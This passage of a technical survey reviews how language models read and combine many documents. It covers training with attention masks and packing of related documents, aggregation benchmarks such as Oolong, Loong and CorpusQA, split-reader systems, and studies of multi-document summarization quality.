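| Answering from retrieved passages | 53.6 | 54.9 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 20.4 | 29.4 |
| Learning from examples in the context | 76.6 | 73.9 |
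| Questions about long documents | 37.2 | 35.7 |
| Summarization | 36.3 | 37.9 |

The score for ranking passages, a test with many passages in the context, rose by 9 points. It should have fallen if masks taught models to ignore other documents. The largest losses were in learning from examples and in questions about long documents.

The effects were also modest and mixed in other comparisons. In *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean-English model, masks raised the average score from 43.38% to 44.48%. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), which used sequences of 2,000 tokens, masks improved reading comprehension by 1.2 points but slightly lowered summarization scores.

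Blocking connections between documents probably helps less when those connections would have been useful. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) makes this argument for documents in different languages. Trillion 7B's developers put such documents in the same sequence and let the model draw on all of them, because a strict mask might hide useful correspondences between the languages.

### Training on related documents

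A model should learn to use information across document boundaries more when neighboring documents are related than when they are random. An early model, *CDLM* (2021), learned from groups of news articles about the same topic, joined by separator tokens. Shi and colleagues applied the idea to 235 million web documents. They converted each document into a vector, found its closest neighbors, and removed near-duplicates that a model could copy. They then arranged the documents in a chain, moving from each one to a similar document they hadn't used, and cut the chain into sequences of 8,192 tokens.

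This changed the order of the training documents but not the documents themselves. The table compares two models of 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It reports exact match for SQuAD and HotpotQA and accuracy for the others.

| Test | Random order | Related documents together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-High (school reading exams) | 39.5 | 41.5 | 2.0 |
| SQuAD (one paragraph) | 26.3 | 30.3 | 4.0 |
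| DROP (reasoning over one paragraph) | 27.2 | 35.7 | 8.5 |
| HotpotQA (two paragraphs) | 10.5 | 21.9 | 11.4 |

HotpotQA's score more than doubled, the largest gain. The gain on DROP was almost as large, although each of its questions concerns a single paragraph. The new order therefore seems to have improved the use of context in general, perhaps especially when a question requires combining facts.

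A rejected variant gives stronger evidence of an effect specific to multi-document questions. It placed each document with its nearest neighbors but allowed popular documents to repeat, which reduced the variety of the training data. The model trained this way did worse than the random-order model on all four of the other reading tests and on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, but it scored higher on HotpotQA, 14.4 to 10.5.

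On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the model trained on related documents scored 32.2 with ten retrieved passages, and the other model scored 28.5. Both scored 17.0 without documents, so better memory doesn't explain the improvement in the final model.

In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention between documents causes such gains. They trained small models on the articles used in HotpotQA, packing together articles that belong to the same question. The models then answered from memory, so the results are only indirect evidence about reading documents in a context.

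Gemma 2 2B answered 63.7% of the questions correctly with two articles per sequence, up from 58.6% with one. When a mask blocked attention between the articles, it scored 61.2%, so about half of the gain remained. With batches twice as large, packing added 5.7 points without the mask and 0.2 with it. Prato and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from attention between documents. The results from the larger batches support this conclusion more clearly than those from the smaller ones.

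Packing more articles into each sequence didn't always help. With ten articles per sequence, accuracy fell to 57.7%, and the share of recalled articles with wrong content rose from 15.5% to 47.4%. The paper suggests that the model's memories of different articles had become mixed together, but it doesn't test this directly.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) placed several rewritten versions of a web page next to the original instead of scattering them through the training data. Models trained this way predicted new text better, and the improvement was larger for long research papers. The models had only 300 million parameters and were tested on text prediction, so the study doesn't show that the method helps with multi-document questions.

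### Training on multi-document questions

Developers can also train a model directly on tasks that require several documents. In *MDCure*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write instructions and answers based on groups of related news articles. They then used another model to score each pair on six criteria, including how well it combined information from different articles, and kept the best 72,000.

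Training on these examples raised Llama-3.1 8B's F1 from 35.5 to 44.7 on HotpotQA and from 27.1 to 43.7 on WikiHop. Its score on ZeroScrolls, a long-context benchmark that includes single-document tasks, also rose from 18.7 to 30.9, so the training helped with more than combining documents. The average relative improvement across all benchmarks was 40.2% for the 8B model and 3.8% for the 70B model. The main comparisons are with the original models and with models trained on other multi-document data. None uses an equal amount of single-document instruction data, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from using several documents.

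In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison. They turned records of AI agents' work into three types of training task, with the same number of tokens for each. *Retrieval* tasks require finding one exact item among similar ones. *Multi-document* tasks require combining files, search results and other outputs. *State tracking* tasks require following a file through repeated edits. All versions of the Qwen3-14B model then received the same final training. The table gives average scores over three attempts.

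| Additional training | LongBench v2 | GraphWalks | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval | 32.1 | 29.8 | 21.6 | 62.9 |
| Multi-document | 32.6 | 33.5 | 19.9 | 63.4 |
| State tracking | 31.9 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 64.2 |

Multi-document training did best on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a large network, while retrieval training did best on MRCR, which requires finding one item among near-copies. But on CorpusQA, whose questions can involve hundreds of documents, multi-document training scored between the other two, and all three scores were within 1.3 points. The differences on LongBench v2 were even smaller. Most of the improvement over the first row therefore doesn't depend on the type of training task. Some of it may come from the 30 billion tokens of general text that each trained version also received and the model in the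 first row did not.

Other developers deliberately build multi-document training questions. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) spreads the facts in each chain over several documents, and *LongZero* (2026) has a model write documents about fictional worlds and then learn to connect facts across them. Adding one retrieval task to this training for every two reasoning tasks raised the average score of a small Qwen3 model from 55.4 to 57.4. The largest gain, from 34.0 to 39.5, was on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over sets of long documents. Practice at finding one exact item, a basic skill that many single-document questions require, can therefore improve scores on multi-document questions.

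## Questions that depend on every document

Some questions require a model to use every document in its context. To count how many of 100 companies made a profit, for example, a model has to read all 100 reports, and a single mistake can make the count wrong. In contrast, the documents that Levy and colleagues added to a context were distractors, which a model could safely ignore.

### How small errors add up

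The chance of reading every item correctly shrinks as the number of items grows, in the same way as the chance of finding every evidence document. If a model reads each of n items correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it reads all n correctly with probability p^n.

| Items (n) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
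| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 2,000 | almost 0 | 14% |

A model that misreads one item in a hundred looks reliable on single items, but it has only a 37% chance of reading 100 items without a mistake.

The final answer can still be right if errors cancel. Suppose that 50 of the 100 companies made a profit and the model misreads 1% of the reports. The count stays correct if the model mistakes as many profits for losses as losses for profits. This raises the chance of a correct count from 37%, the chance of no misreadings, to 47%. Errors rarely cancel when the model adds up sums of money, because they would have to be equal and opposite. Misreadings matter less for a question about the most profitable company, since most of them don't change which company comes first.

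Errors can also bunch together. A model that reads everything correctly in 90% of attempts and misreads a tenth of the items in the other 10% still reads 99% of items correctly on average, but its chance of reading all 100 correctly is 90%, not the 37% expected if errors were independent. Accuracy on single items therefore isn't enough to predict accuracy on a whole set. The formula also assumes that p stays the same as the context fills up, which may not be true.

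### From 2 to 2,000 short items

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* measures how scores change with the number of items on eight tasks. One task is to add up the answers to simple arithmetic problems. The other seven are to count odd numbers, positive film reviews, technology news articles, paragraphs in English, names of people, uses of the word "women" in tweets, and passages in which "apple" means the company.

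To select items that were easy individually, the researchers gave nine models 2,500 items per task (250 articles for the news task), one at a time, and kept only those that all nine got right. They then tested sixteen models on sets of 2 to 2,000 items, or up to 200 for news. Seven of the sixteen, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had not taken part in the filtering, but the researchers expected them to do about as well on single items. An answer had to be exactly right to count.

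Success rates fell slightly as sets grew to about 100 items, then collapsed. Every model's rate dropped noticeably above 200 items, none exceeded 40% at 1,000 or more, and all were below 20% at 2,000. Averaged over all tasks and set sizes, GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 81.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, 37.7%. Shuffling the items made little difference.

A collapse like this can happen even if a model reads each item equally well in small and large sets. With p fixed at 0.999, the formula also gives a slight decline up to 100 items, followed by 37% at 1,000 and 14% at 2,000. Another possible cause is the limit of 20,000 tokens on each model's output. In the largest sets, that leaves ten tokens per item, so a model that works through the items one by one may reach the limit before it finishes.

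#### Item count and length

Adding items also lengthens the context, so the researchers kept the number of items fixed and added filler to each one, raising the average length from about 136 tokens to 326. Success rates stayed broadly similar, wherever in the item they put the filler. However, the filler was easy to ignore because it repeated the same few sentences about grass and sky, between markers that labelled it as irrelevant. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, adding essays or even blank spaces lowered the scores of small models.

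The researchers also calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, on a scale from −1 to 1. Success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. Among sets with the same number of items, its correlation with length ranged from −0.05 to 0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero.

These figures suggest that the number of items matters more than length, but they don't measure the effect of each. They combine tasks whose items range from a single number to a news article of about 370 words. If the tasks with longer items are easier, length will look less harmful than it is.

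#### Reading errors and combining errors

To locate the mistakes, the researchers had twelve of the models label every item before giving the total. In some runs the model misread an item, in some it labeled the items correctly but totaled them wrongly, and in some it made both kinds of mistake. With more than 100 items, runs with both kinds made up about 25% to 45% of failures. Answers that the researchers' software couldn't read also became common, reaching nearly 30% at 2,000 items.

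The errors were far from independent. Grok 4 Fast misread at least one item in 22.4% of its runs, and an average of 117 items in each of those. The average set had about 358 items, so it misread roughly 7% of all items. More than half of the runs used sets of 50 or more items, and nearly all of those sets would have contained an error if the errors had been independent. Instead, the errors were concentrated in fewer runs, perhaps those with the largest sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 5.5 misread items in the runs where it misread any.

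Models left out some items in 171 of 4,620 runs and suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those, so users would rarely have known that items were missing.

The study provides less evidence about long documents, because apart from the news articles, its items average between 1 and 56 words. A model reading an annual report has many more chances to make an error. Exact scoring also treats a count of 999 instead of 1,000 as a complete failure, although the difference would hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether most reviews are positive.

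### Counting with the labels supplied

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, give partial credit for near misses. If the correct number is y and the model answers ŷ, the score is

0.75^|y − ŷ|.

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. This is still strict for large counts, since an error of ten is only 1% when the correct count is 1,000.

The benchmark has two parts. Oolong-synth joins short texts, each with a date and a user ID, into long lists. A model has to classify the texts and then answer a question about the whole list, such as which category is most common or how the mix changed after a certain date. Oolong-real uses transcripts of a show in which people play *Dungeons & Dragons*. Its questions are about dice rolls and spells, which fans of the show had counted by hand. Most of the models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000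 tokens.

Bertsch and colleagues then printed the correct category next to every text in Oolong-synth, so models no longer had to classify the texts themselves. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points for the four models tested, and the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer lists. Most of the lost points therefore came from errors in selecting and combining the relevant entries rather than from misclassification.

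This result applies to texts that are easy to classify, because the researchers chose the datasets for their simplicity and removed the hardest examples. Reading was a bigger obstacle in DocScope, which includes tables and charts.

Some low scores come from missing answers. On Oolong-synth at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it reached its output limit while reasoning. GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all questions. The newer GPT-5.2 got 52.8% of its attempted questions right, but it attempted only 32%, so it answered about 17% of all questions correctly.

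Newer models still lose accuracy as the list grows. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on Oolong-synth and on RULER, an older benchmark that consists mostly of finding planted items.

| Tokens | RULER | Oolong-synth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.4 | 71.8 |
| 20,000 | 93.8 | 66.6 |
| 40,000 | 95.4 | 60.0 |
| 80,000 | 95.4 | 53.9 |
| 160,000 | 92.9 | 55.6 |
| 320,000 | 95.4 | 47.9 |

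With only 30 Oolong-synth questions at each length, the small differences between neighboring rows may be due to chance. The overall fall of 24 points is harder to attribute to chance, especially as the RULER score hardly moved. GPT-5.4 could still find single items in 320,000 tokens, but it had more trouble computing an answer from all the items. In *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6-sol scored 64% on Oolong-synth at 128,000 tokens when it read the text directly, and between 70% and 86% when it could use tools.

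This difficulty can also arise with a single document. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on questions about one transcript of about 55,000 tokens, where an answer can depend on dozens of details spread over hours of conversation. Giving GPT-5 a search tool instead of the full transcript lowered its score by 16 points, about the same as the 18-point loss with two transcripts. Comparing single-document and multi-document questions can therefore mislead if one set requires many more details than the other.

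### Comparing, grouping and chaining in Loong

Loong tests the same problem on whole reports, judgments and papers. Besides spotlight locating, which needs evidence from only one document, it has three types of question that draw on many:

- *Comparison* asks a model to list values from several documents in order, find the highest or lowest, or name every document within a given range.
- *Clustering* asks it to group the documents, for example by sorting court judgments by type of case or picking out which papers cite a given paper and which ones that paper cites.
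- *Chain of reasoning* asks it to follow a trend through successive reports, put papers in the order in which they cite each other, or match the facts of each legal case to its verdict.

In their 2024 tests, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 0 to 100. If a context was too long for a model, they left out documents until it fit. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 70.4 in the shortest contexts to 31.1 in the longest, but its 128,000-token window couldn't hold the longest ones, so some of its evidence was missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro's window could hold every context in full. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's average grades, with the share of perfect answers in parentheses.

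| Tokens in context | Locating | Comparison | Clustering | Chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–50,000 | 75.0 (60%) | 54.9 (28%) | 56.2 (23%) | 70.6 (37%) |
| 50,000–100,000 | 76.5 (57%) | 54.5 (34%) | 44.6 (9%) | 64.9 (34%) |
| 100,000–200,000 | 81.3 (56%) | 44.7 (20%) | 39.9 (5%) | 58.4 (36%) |
| 200,000–250,000 | 62.2 (49%) | 43.1 (20%) | 36.5 (0%) | 68.5 (49%) |
| All | 75.0 (56%) | 49.9 (27%) | 44.1 (9%) | 65.0 (37%) |

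Even in the shortest contexts, comparison and clustering scored about 20 points below locating, so length can't explain the whole gap. LongBench Pro's gap between full and partial tasks was smaller, at 7 to 11 points.

Clustering most clearly shows how scores fall when a question depends on every document. Its average grade fell by about 20 points between the shortest and longest contexts, and its share of perfect answers fell to zero. A single misplaced document makes an answer imperfect, and longer contexts probably contain more documents to place. Chain scores declined less and were higher in the longest contexts than in the middle ones. The rows contain different questions, so some of the differences may come from the questions rather than the length.

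More recent tests show the same broad order. *Realize What Matters* compares ten systems on Loong, nine of them built on the small 2026 model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. All ten did best on locating questions. The strongest, R3Con, gave perfect answers to 66.0% of these, 50.0% of comparisons, 33.7% of chains and 23.3% of clustering questions. These systems organize or search the documents before answering, so the scores don't show how well the model would do if it read everything at once.

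### Computed answers in CorpusQA

Finding the correct answer to a question about dozens of long reports by hand is slow and error-prone, so *CorpusQA* computes its answers from a database. It uses three language models to extract figures from each document that lacks ready-made data, and keeps only the values on which a clear majority of the extractions agree. It then puts the figures in one table, translates each question into a database query, and runs the query to get the answer. The tested models receive the original documents but not the table.

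The questions concern companies, universities and property. An easy one asks for the five universities with the highest enrollment. A hard one asks for the average graduation rate of universities that admit fewer than half of their applicants, and then for the universities in that group whose rate exceeds the average by more than 15 points.

The benchmark has four context sizes. Every document has at least 10,240 tokens. The smallest contexts average 92,500 tokens, so they contain about nine documents at most, while those in the "1M" set average 905,000 tokens and contain at most 88. Only the two largest sets can have hundreds of documents per question. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro when it read everything at once, when it read one piece at a time and kept updating short notes, and when it received only the passages a search tool selected.

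| Context set | Everything at once | Running notes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 80.2% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| 1M | 50.7% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| 4M | Too long | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| 10M | Too long | 11.1% | 1.2% |

Search did badly because it discards most of the text. For some of the largest sets, it returned fewer passages than there were documents, so it couldn't have covered them all. Running notes did better than search at every size, but reading everything at once worked best when the text fit.

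The fall from 80.2% to 50.7% is large, but smaller than independent errors would produce. The 1M contexts are 9.8 times as long as the 128K ones. If they have about 9.8 times as many documents, and the model has an independent chance of failing on each document, accuracy would fall to 0.802^9.8, or about 12%. This calculation also underestimates accuracy for the other two models tested at both sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiniMax-M1.

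One likely reason is that many answers don't depend on every figure being exact. A misread enrollment figure, for example, rarely changes the top five. The other is that some failures have nothing to do with the number of documents. A model that misunderstands a formula gets the answer wrong whether it has nine documents or 88.

People find these questions hard too. An expert correctly answered 9 of 12 questions in the 128K set, taking about 18 minutes each, and 6 of 12 in the 1M set. The expert finished none of the 1M questions within the 90-minute limit. These samples are too small for a close comparison with the models.

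### Reading each document separately

Splitting the work can show why a model fails. A separate reader, which can be another copy of the model, makes notes on each document, and then a combiner answers the question from the notes. The failure is in reading if the notes are wrong, and in combining if the notes are right but the answer is wrong.

For example, suppose the question is which of Alder, Birch and Cedar had the highest revenue. Cedar's report gives its figures in thousands of dollars. If the reader notes "655,000" without the unit, the combiner will pick Alder, with $420 million, although Cedar's revenue was $655 million. The notes show that the mistake happened before the comparison.

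Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-RAG*, built a system of this kind:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the question into a list of facts to look for. It can't see the documents at this stage.
2. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, searches each document separately for those facts and writes a report on what it found.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro combines the reports into an answer.

The test of the system used 102 English questions from Loong, each with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of input, and GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 100. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions with either all the documents at once or only the passages from an ordinary search.

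| Question type (number) | All documents at once | One reader per document | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating (27) | 86.6 | 74.2 | 69.7 |
| Comparison (15) | 42.7 | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| Clustering (49) | 67.1 | 57.2 | 15.4 |
| Chain of reasoning (11) | 60.9 | 44.1 | 14.8 |
| All (102) | 68.0 | 58.1 | 33.0 |
| Cost per question | $0.273 | $0.103 | $0.080 |

Using separate readers cost 62% less than giving Gemini 2.5 Pro all the documents at once, but used only 19% fewer tokens, so most of the saving came from using a cheaper model. The overall score was 9.9 points lower, and the share of perfect answers fell from 31.4% to 18.6%.

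Checking every document helps with clustering, where it scored 57.2 and ordinary search scored 15.4. Ordinary search did much better on locating, where the answer needs only one document.

The locating questions need evidence from only one document, so there is little to combine, yet the score still fell by 12.4 points compared with reading everything at once. Most of this loss probably came from searching for facts or writing the reports. The loss on clustering was similar, at 9.9 points, so it could have the same cause. Akay and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model reasons less well and that the instructions may be too vague for technical papers. They don't report how accurate the readers' reports were, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from reading and how much from combining.

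The two methods scored almost the same on comparison questions. This could mean that reading the documents together caused no extra confusion on these questions, or that reading them separately removed some errors and introduced others. Fifteen questions are too few to establish either explanation.

Chain questions had the largest loss, 16.8 points, but there were only 11 of them. A loss is expected because one document may determine what to look for in the next. *Realize What Matters* illustrates this with the novel *Dracula*. A newspaper article describes an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, and the ship's log records the captain's plan to tie his hands to the wheel. A reader who sees only the article can't tell that the dead man is the captain or that his death matters to a question about Dracula's victims.

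R3Con, the system in that paper, tries to solve the problem by writing notes on every document twice. In the second round, the model rereads each document together with the first-round notes on all the others. It then puts the relevant facts into a table or another structure and writes code to compute the answer. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on Loong and 18.1 on CorpusQA without the notes, and by 4.5 and 7.4 points without the structured data. But using fewer rounds of notes made little difference, so most questions in these benchmarks may not need the kind of rereading that the *Dracula* example does.

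On CorpusQA, R3Con with the small Qwen model scored 71% and cost $439 in total. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 70% with Claude Sonnet 5 and cost $1,625.

Splitting the work can also lose information that looks unimportant in each part but matters to the whole. Sandlund trained a small model to divide a text among copies of itself, each with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and merge their results. On Oolong-synth, it roughly matched GPT-5.4 once the text was longer than about 40,000 tokens. But on RULER's task of finding the most common words in a list, its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Sandlund attributes this to a way of combining counts that discards information. For instance, if each copy reports only the most common words in its piece, a word that always falls just below the cutoff will be missing from the total, even if it is the most common overall.

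Keeping a full record avoids this, but models don't do it automatically. One task in *LongHarness Bench* contains 700 memos with 2,500 statements, and the model must find the 15 memos that contradict the rest. GPT-5.6-sol found exactly those 15 in 44% of attempts when it read the memos directly. With mini-swe-agent, which lets a model work with files and run scripts, it succeeded every time at half the cost. With OpenCode, a similar tool, it succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

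## Summarizing one source and summarizing several

A summary has no single correct wording, unlike a count of profitable companies, which is either right or wrong. Two good summaries of the same text can also make different points. Graders therefore judge a summary by properties such as how many important points it covers and whether the sources support its claims.

Summarizing several documents is generally harder than summarizing one, according to *Surveying the Landscape of Text Summarization with Deep Learning* (2023), because there is more text, the documents repeat each other, and the summary has to be coherent across all of them. The sources may also disagree, as in the peer reviews of scientific papers used by *PeerSum* (2022), which an editor has to sum up in one verdict. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, about 9% of papers had at least two reviewers whose ratings differed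 by five or more points on a ten-point scale.

### Three studies that disagree

Suppose that three invented trials test whether a daily breathing exercise lowers blood pressure, in millimeters of mercury (mmHg).

| Trial | Participants | Duration | Average reduction | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 weeks | 9 mmHg | None |
| B | 100 | 12 weeks | 6 mmHg | None |
| C | 840 | 12 weeks | 1 mmHg | Dizziness in 3% |

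Anyone summarizing trial C alone can simply restate its row. Summarizing all three takes more work:

- Merge repeated points. The duration needs one mention, not three.
- Weigh the disagreement. A plain average of the three results is 5.3 mmHg. Weighting each trial by its participants gives (60 × 9 + 100 × 6 + 840 × 1) / 1,000 = 2.0 mmHg.
- Cover each source. Without trial C, readers would miss the weakest result and the only side effect.
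- Attribute claims. Readers need to know that the 9 mmHg comes from the smallest trial.

The sentence "The exercise lowered blood pressure by 9 mmHg in one trial and 6 mmHg in another" is true and supported by the trials, but it is misleading as a summary of all three because it leaves one out. The weighted average of 2.0 mmHg is a fair summary, although it doesn't appear in any of the trials.

### The Document Understanding Conferences

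The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of summarization contests, the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), in 2001. They aimed to advance automatic summarization and let researchers take part in large-scale experiments, according to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*. The contests' roadmap, outlined in Dang's *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007* (2007), lists the move from one document to several as a step from simple to demanding tasks.

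The 2001 and 2002 Document Understanding Conference contests had separate tasks for summarizing one news article and summarizing several. To score a summary, a judge split one person's reference summary into clauses and estimated how much of each clause the summary covered. The average, called coverage, ran from 0 to 1 in 2002. *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire* (Nenkova, 2005) gives the 2002 results for both tasks. Both sets of results include 100-word summaries scored on the same scale, so the two tasks can be compared directly.

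| 100-word summaries, 2002 | One article | Set of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten human writers | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Best system | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Average of the five systems listed in both tasks | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Opening words of the article, or of the newest one in the set | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The human writers' coverage fell by 0.17 between the two tasks, as much as the five systems' did, probably because 100 words can hold much less of a set than of one article, so two writers are more likely to choose different points. Some of the systems' loss probably has the same cause. But the systems lost half their coverage and the people only a third, so the systems may also have had trouble with the sets themselves.

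Coverage also varied with the subject. In the 2004 contest, it was 0.49 for a set of articles about a bombing in Jerusalem and 0.10 for a set about North Korea's nuclear program. Nenkova suggests that a bombing is easier to summarize because everyone knows what the summary should include, such as the place, the attacker and the casualties.

The organizers dropped the 100-word task for single articles after 2002. No system had done significantly better than copying the first 100 words, because reporters put the most important facts at the top. *DUC in context*, a review of the contests, calls the task "much less interesting than expected". But eight of the ten human writers beat the first 100 words, and Nenkova considered the problem unsolved. Systems could more easily show progress with sets of articles. In 2001, eight of twelve systems did significantly better than the opening of a single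 article.

### How many sources a summary needs

A summary of several articles may draw on only one of them, just as a multi-document question may need only one document. Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, starting with nine topics from MultiNews, a dataset of news articles with reference summaries. People had already matched each statement in these topics' summaries to the articles. Each topic had four articles, but the best one covered 70% of the statements, and two together covered 95%.

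The researchers then automated the check. Their program picks the article that covers the most statements, adds the one that contributes the most new ones, and so on. If cov_k is the share that k articles cover, out of everything that all n articles cover, then

dispersion = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cov_k), summed from k = 1 to n.

A score of zero means that one article is enough. If one article covers 70%, two cover 95% and three cover everything, the score is (0.30 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.035. The published scores appear to be multiplied by 100, which would make this 3.5.

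| Dataset | Documents per topic | Summary length (tokens) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP-10 | 10 | 28 | 0.1 |
| MultiNews | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 |
| DUC 2003–04 | 10 | 102 | 6.6 |
| DUC 2001–02 | 10 | 235 | 10.2 |
| DUC 2006–07 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 |

The summaries from the old contests draw on more sources than those in the two newer datasets. Longer summaries tend to need more sources because they have room for details that only some articles mention, but the MultiNews summaries draw on few sources despite their length.

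Wolhandler and colleagues also trained a summarization model, PRIMERA, on only the best article for each topic. On MultiNews, it scored 19.5 on ROUGE-2, which measures word pairs shared with the reference summary, compared with 19.4 when it had every article. On DUC, using only the best article lowered the score from 8.7 to 7.0. The researchers used the reference summary to choose that article, which an ordinary system can't do. The MultiNews result shows that one article often contains enough for a good score, but not that a model could identify that article.

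The measure was unreliable on medical studies, partly because the software failed to match abbreviations with full terms. The measure also checks each statement against a single source, so it misses conclusions that follow only from several studies together, such as the average of 2.0 mmHg.

### Changing the balance of the sources

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested whether summaries reflect the balance of opinion in their sources. They used Rotten Tomatoes, which gives the share of positive reviews for each film and a short summary by the site's staff. Films in the dataset had about 27 reviews each. A separate model rated how positive each summary was, and the researchers calculated R², which is 1 if these ratings follow the share of positive reviews perfectly.

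R² was 0.70 for summaries by the staff, 0.81 for those by GPT-4 and at most 0.61 for those by the other models. The researchers then took films with mixed reviews and removed the positive or the negative ones, a tenth at a time. GPT-4's R² was only 0.46 on these altered sets. For most models, the tone of the summary changed less than the balance of the reviews.

DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized the original summaries. This would help explain why GPT-4's R² fell so much while that of Flan-T5-XL, the best of the other models, fell only from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4's prompt also named the film, so the model could have relied on the film's reputation, which doesn't change when reviews are removed. However, the first test used all kinds of films and the second only those with mixed reviews, so the two sets of R² values aren't strictly comparable.

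The order of the reviews also affected the tone, although it shouldn't matter. GPT-4 was among the models least affected.

Choosing among several drafts helped the smaller models. When the researchers had PRIMERA write five varied drafts and chose the one closest in tone to the reviews, its R² rose from 0.61 to 0.75. PRIMERA could therefore often write a balanced summary, even if it didn't produce one by default. GPT-4's R² rose by less than 0.01.

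In a similar test with clinical trials, the researchers used a program to classify whether each summary reported a significant effect, then compared the classification with the statistical result. The two matched for 64% of GPT-4's summaries. In reviews with conflicting evidence, 53% matched after the researchers removed trials to reverse the result. The program is a crude measure, since even summaries by human experts matched only 69% of the time.

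These tests have no single-document counterpart, because a single review or trial has no balance of sources to change.

### Invented, irrelevant and missing points

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave five models sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents and asked for a list of the points about one subtopic. Despite the title, no set had just one document. The documents were artificial news articles and conversations of about 750 words, built around known facts. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' points with these facts to produce two scores:

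- *Recall* is the share of the relevant facts that the summary includes.
- The *hallucination rate* is the share of the summary's points that match none of those facts.

The hallucination rate was 20% to 45% for news and 52% to 75% for conversations. Going from two documents to ten changed it by no more than about 5 points for most models and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Recall fell more clearly, partly because the average number of relevant facts in the news sets rose from 5.2 to 9.2. If a model always listed five correct points, its recall would drop from 96% to 54%. The average context also grew, from about 1,800 tokens to 8,600.

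Few of the unmatched points were made up. The researchers read more than 700 points from summaries of two documents, and in the news summaries at most 9% of each model's errors were fabrications. More often, a point was true but too general, repeated another point or belonged to a different subtopic. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the content was made up.

Other results show problems specific to using several sources. When the prompt asked only for information that at least two documents shared, the average hallucination rate rose by 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. Most of the errors in the news summaries were information that only one document mentioned, so the models had trouble checking whether sources agreed.

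The researchers also asked models about subtopics that none of the documents discussed, and told them to reply in such cases that there was nothing to report. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Models made this mistake more often when given more documents, but the reason could be the added length rather than the number of documents.

### Coverage and citations in a hundred documents

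The artificial documents came from *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), which used them for a larger test. Each of its ten collections has about 100 documents and 93,000 tokens. A model has to list the points about a subtopic and cite every document in which each point appears. The 92 tasks average nearly seven points each, and every point appears in at least five documents.

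A summary scores 100 for each point it covers fully, 50 for each it covers partly and 0 for each it misses. The citation score for a covered point is an F1 score that compares the cited documents with the correct ones. The joint score is the average, across all points, of the coverage score (as a fraction) times the citation score. In one example, a summary covers one point fully with a citation score of 29, covers another partly with a citation score of 73, and misses a third. Its joint score is (29 + 0.5 × 73 + 0) / 3 = 21.8.

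In the table, "relevant" means the model received only about 15,000 tokens of the most relevant documents. The human scores come from two people who wrote ten summaries in this condition.

| | Coverage, all | Coverage, relevant | Citation, all | Citation, relevant | Joint, all | Joint, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 81.4 | 22.3 | 50.7 | 18.0 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 76.6 | 16.2 | 54.6 | 11.4 | 43.4 |
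| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 64.1 | 37.8 | 44.6 |
| Human writers | – | 74.5 | – | 73.9 | – | 56.1 |

When given only the relevant documents, two of the three models covered more points than the human writers, but all three had lower citation scores than the writers. When Claude and GPT-4o were given the whole collection, their citation scores fell far more than their coverage scores.

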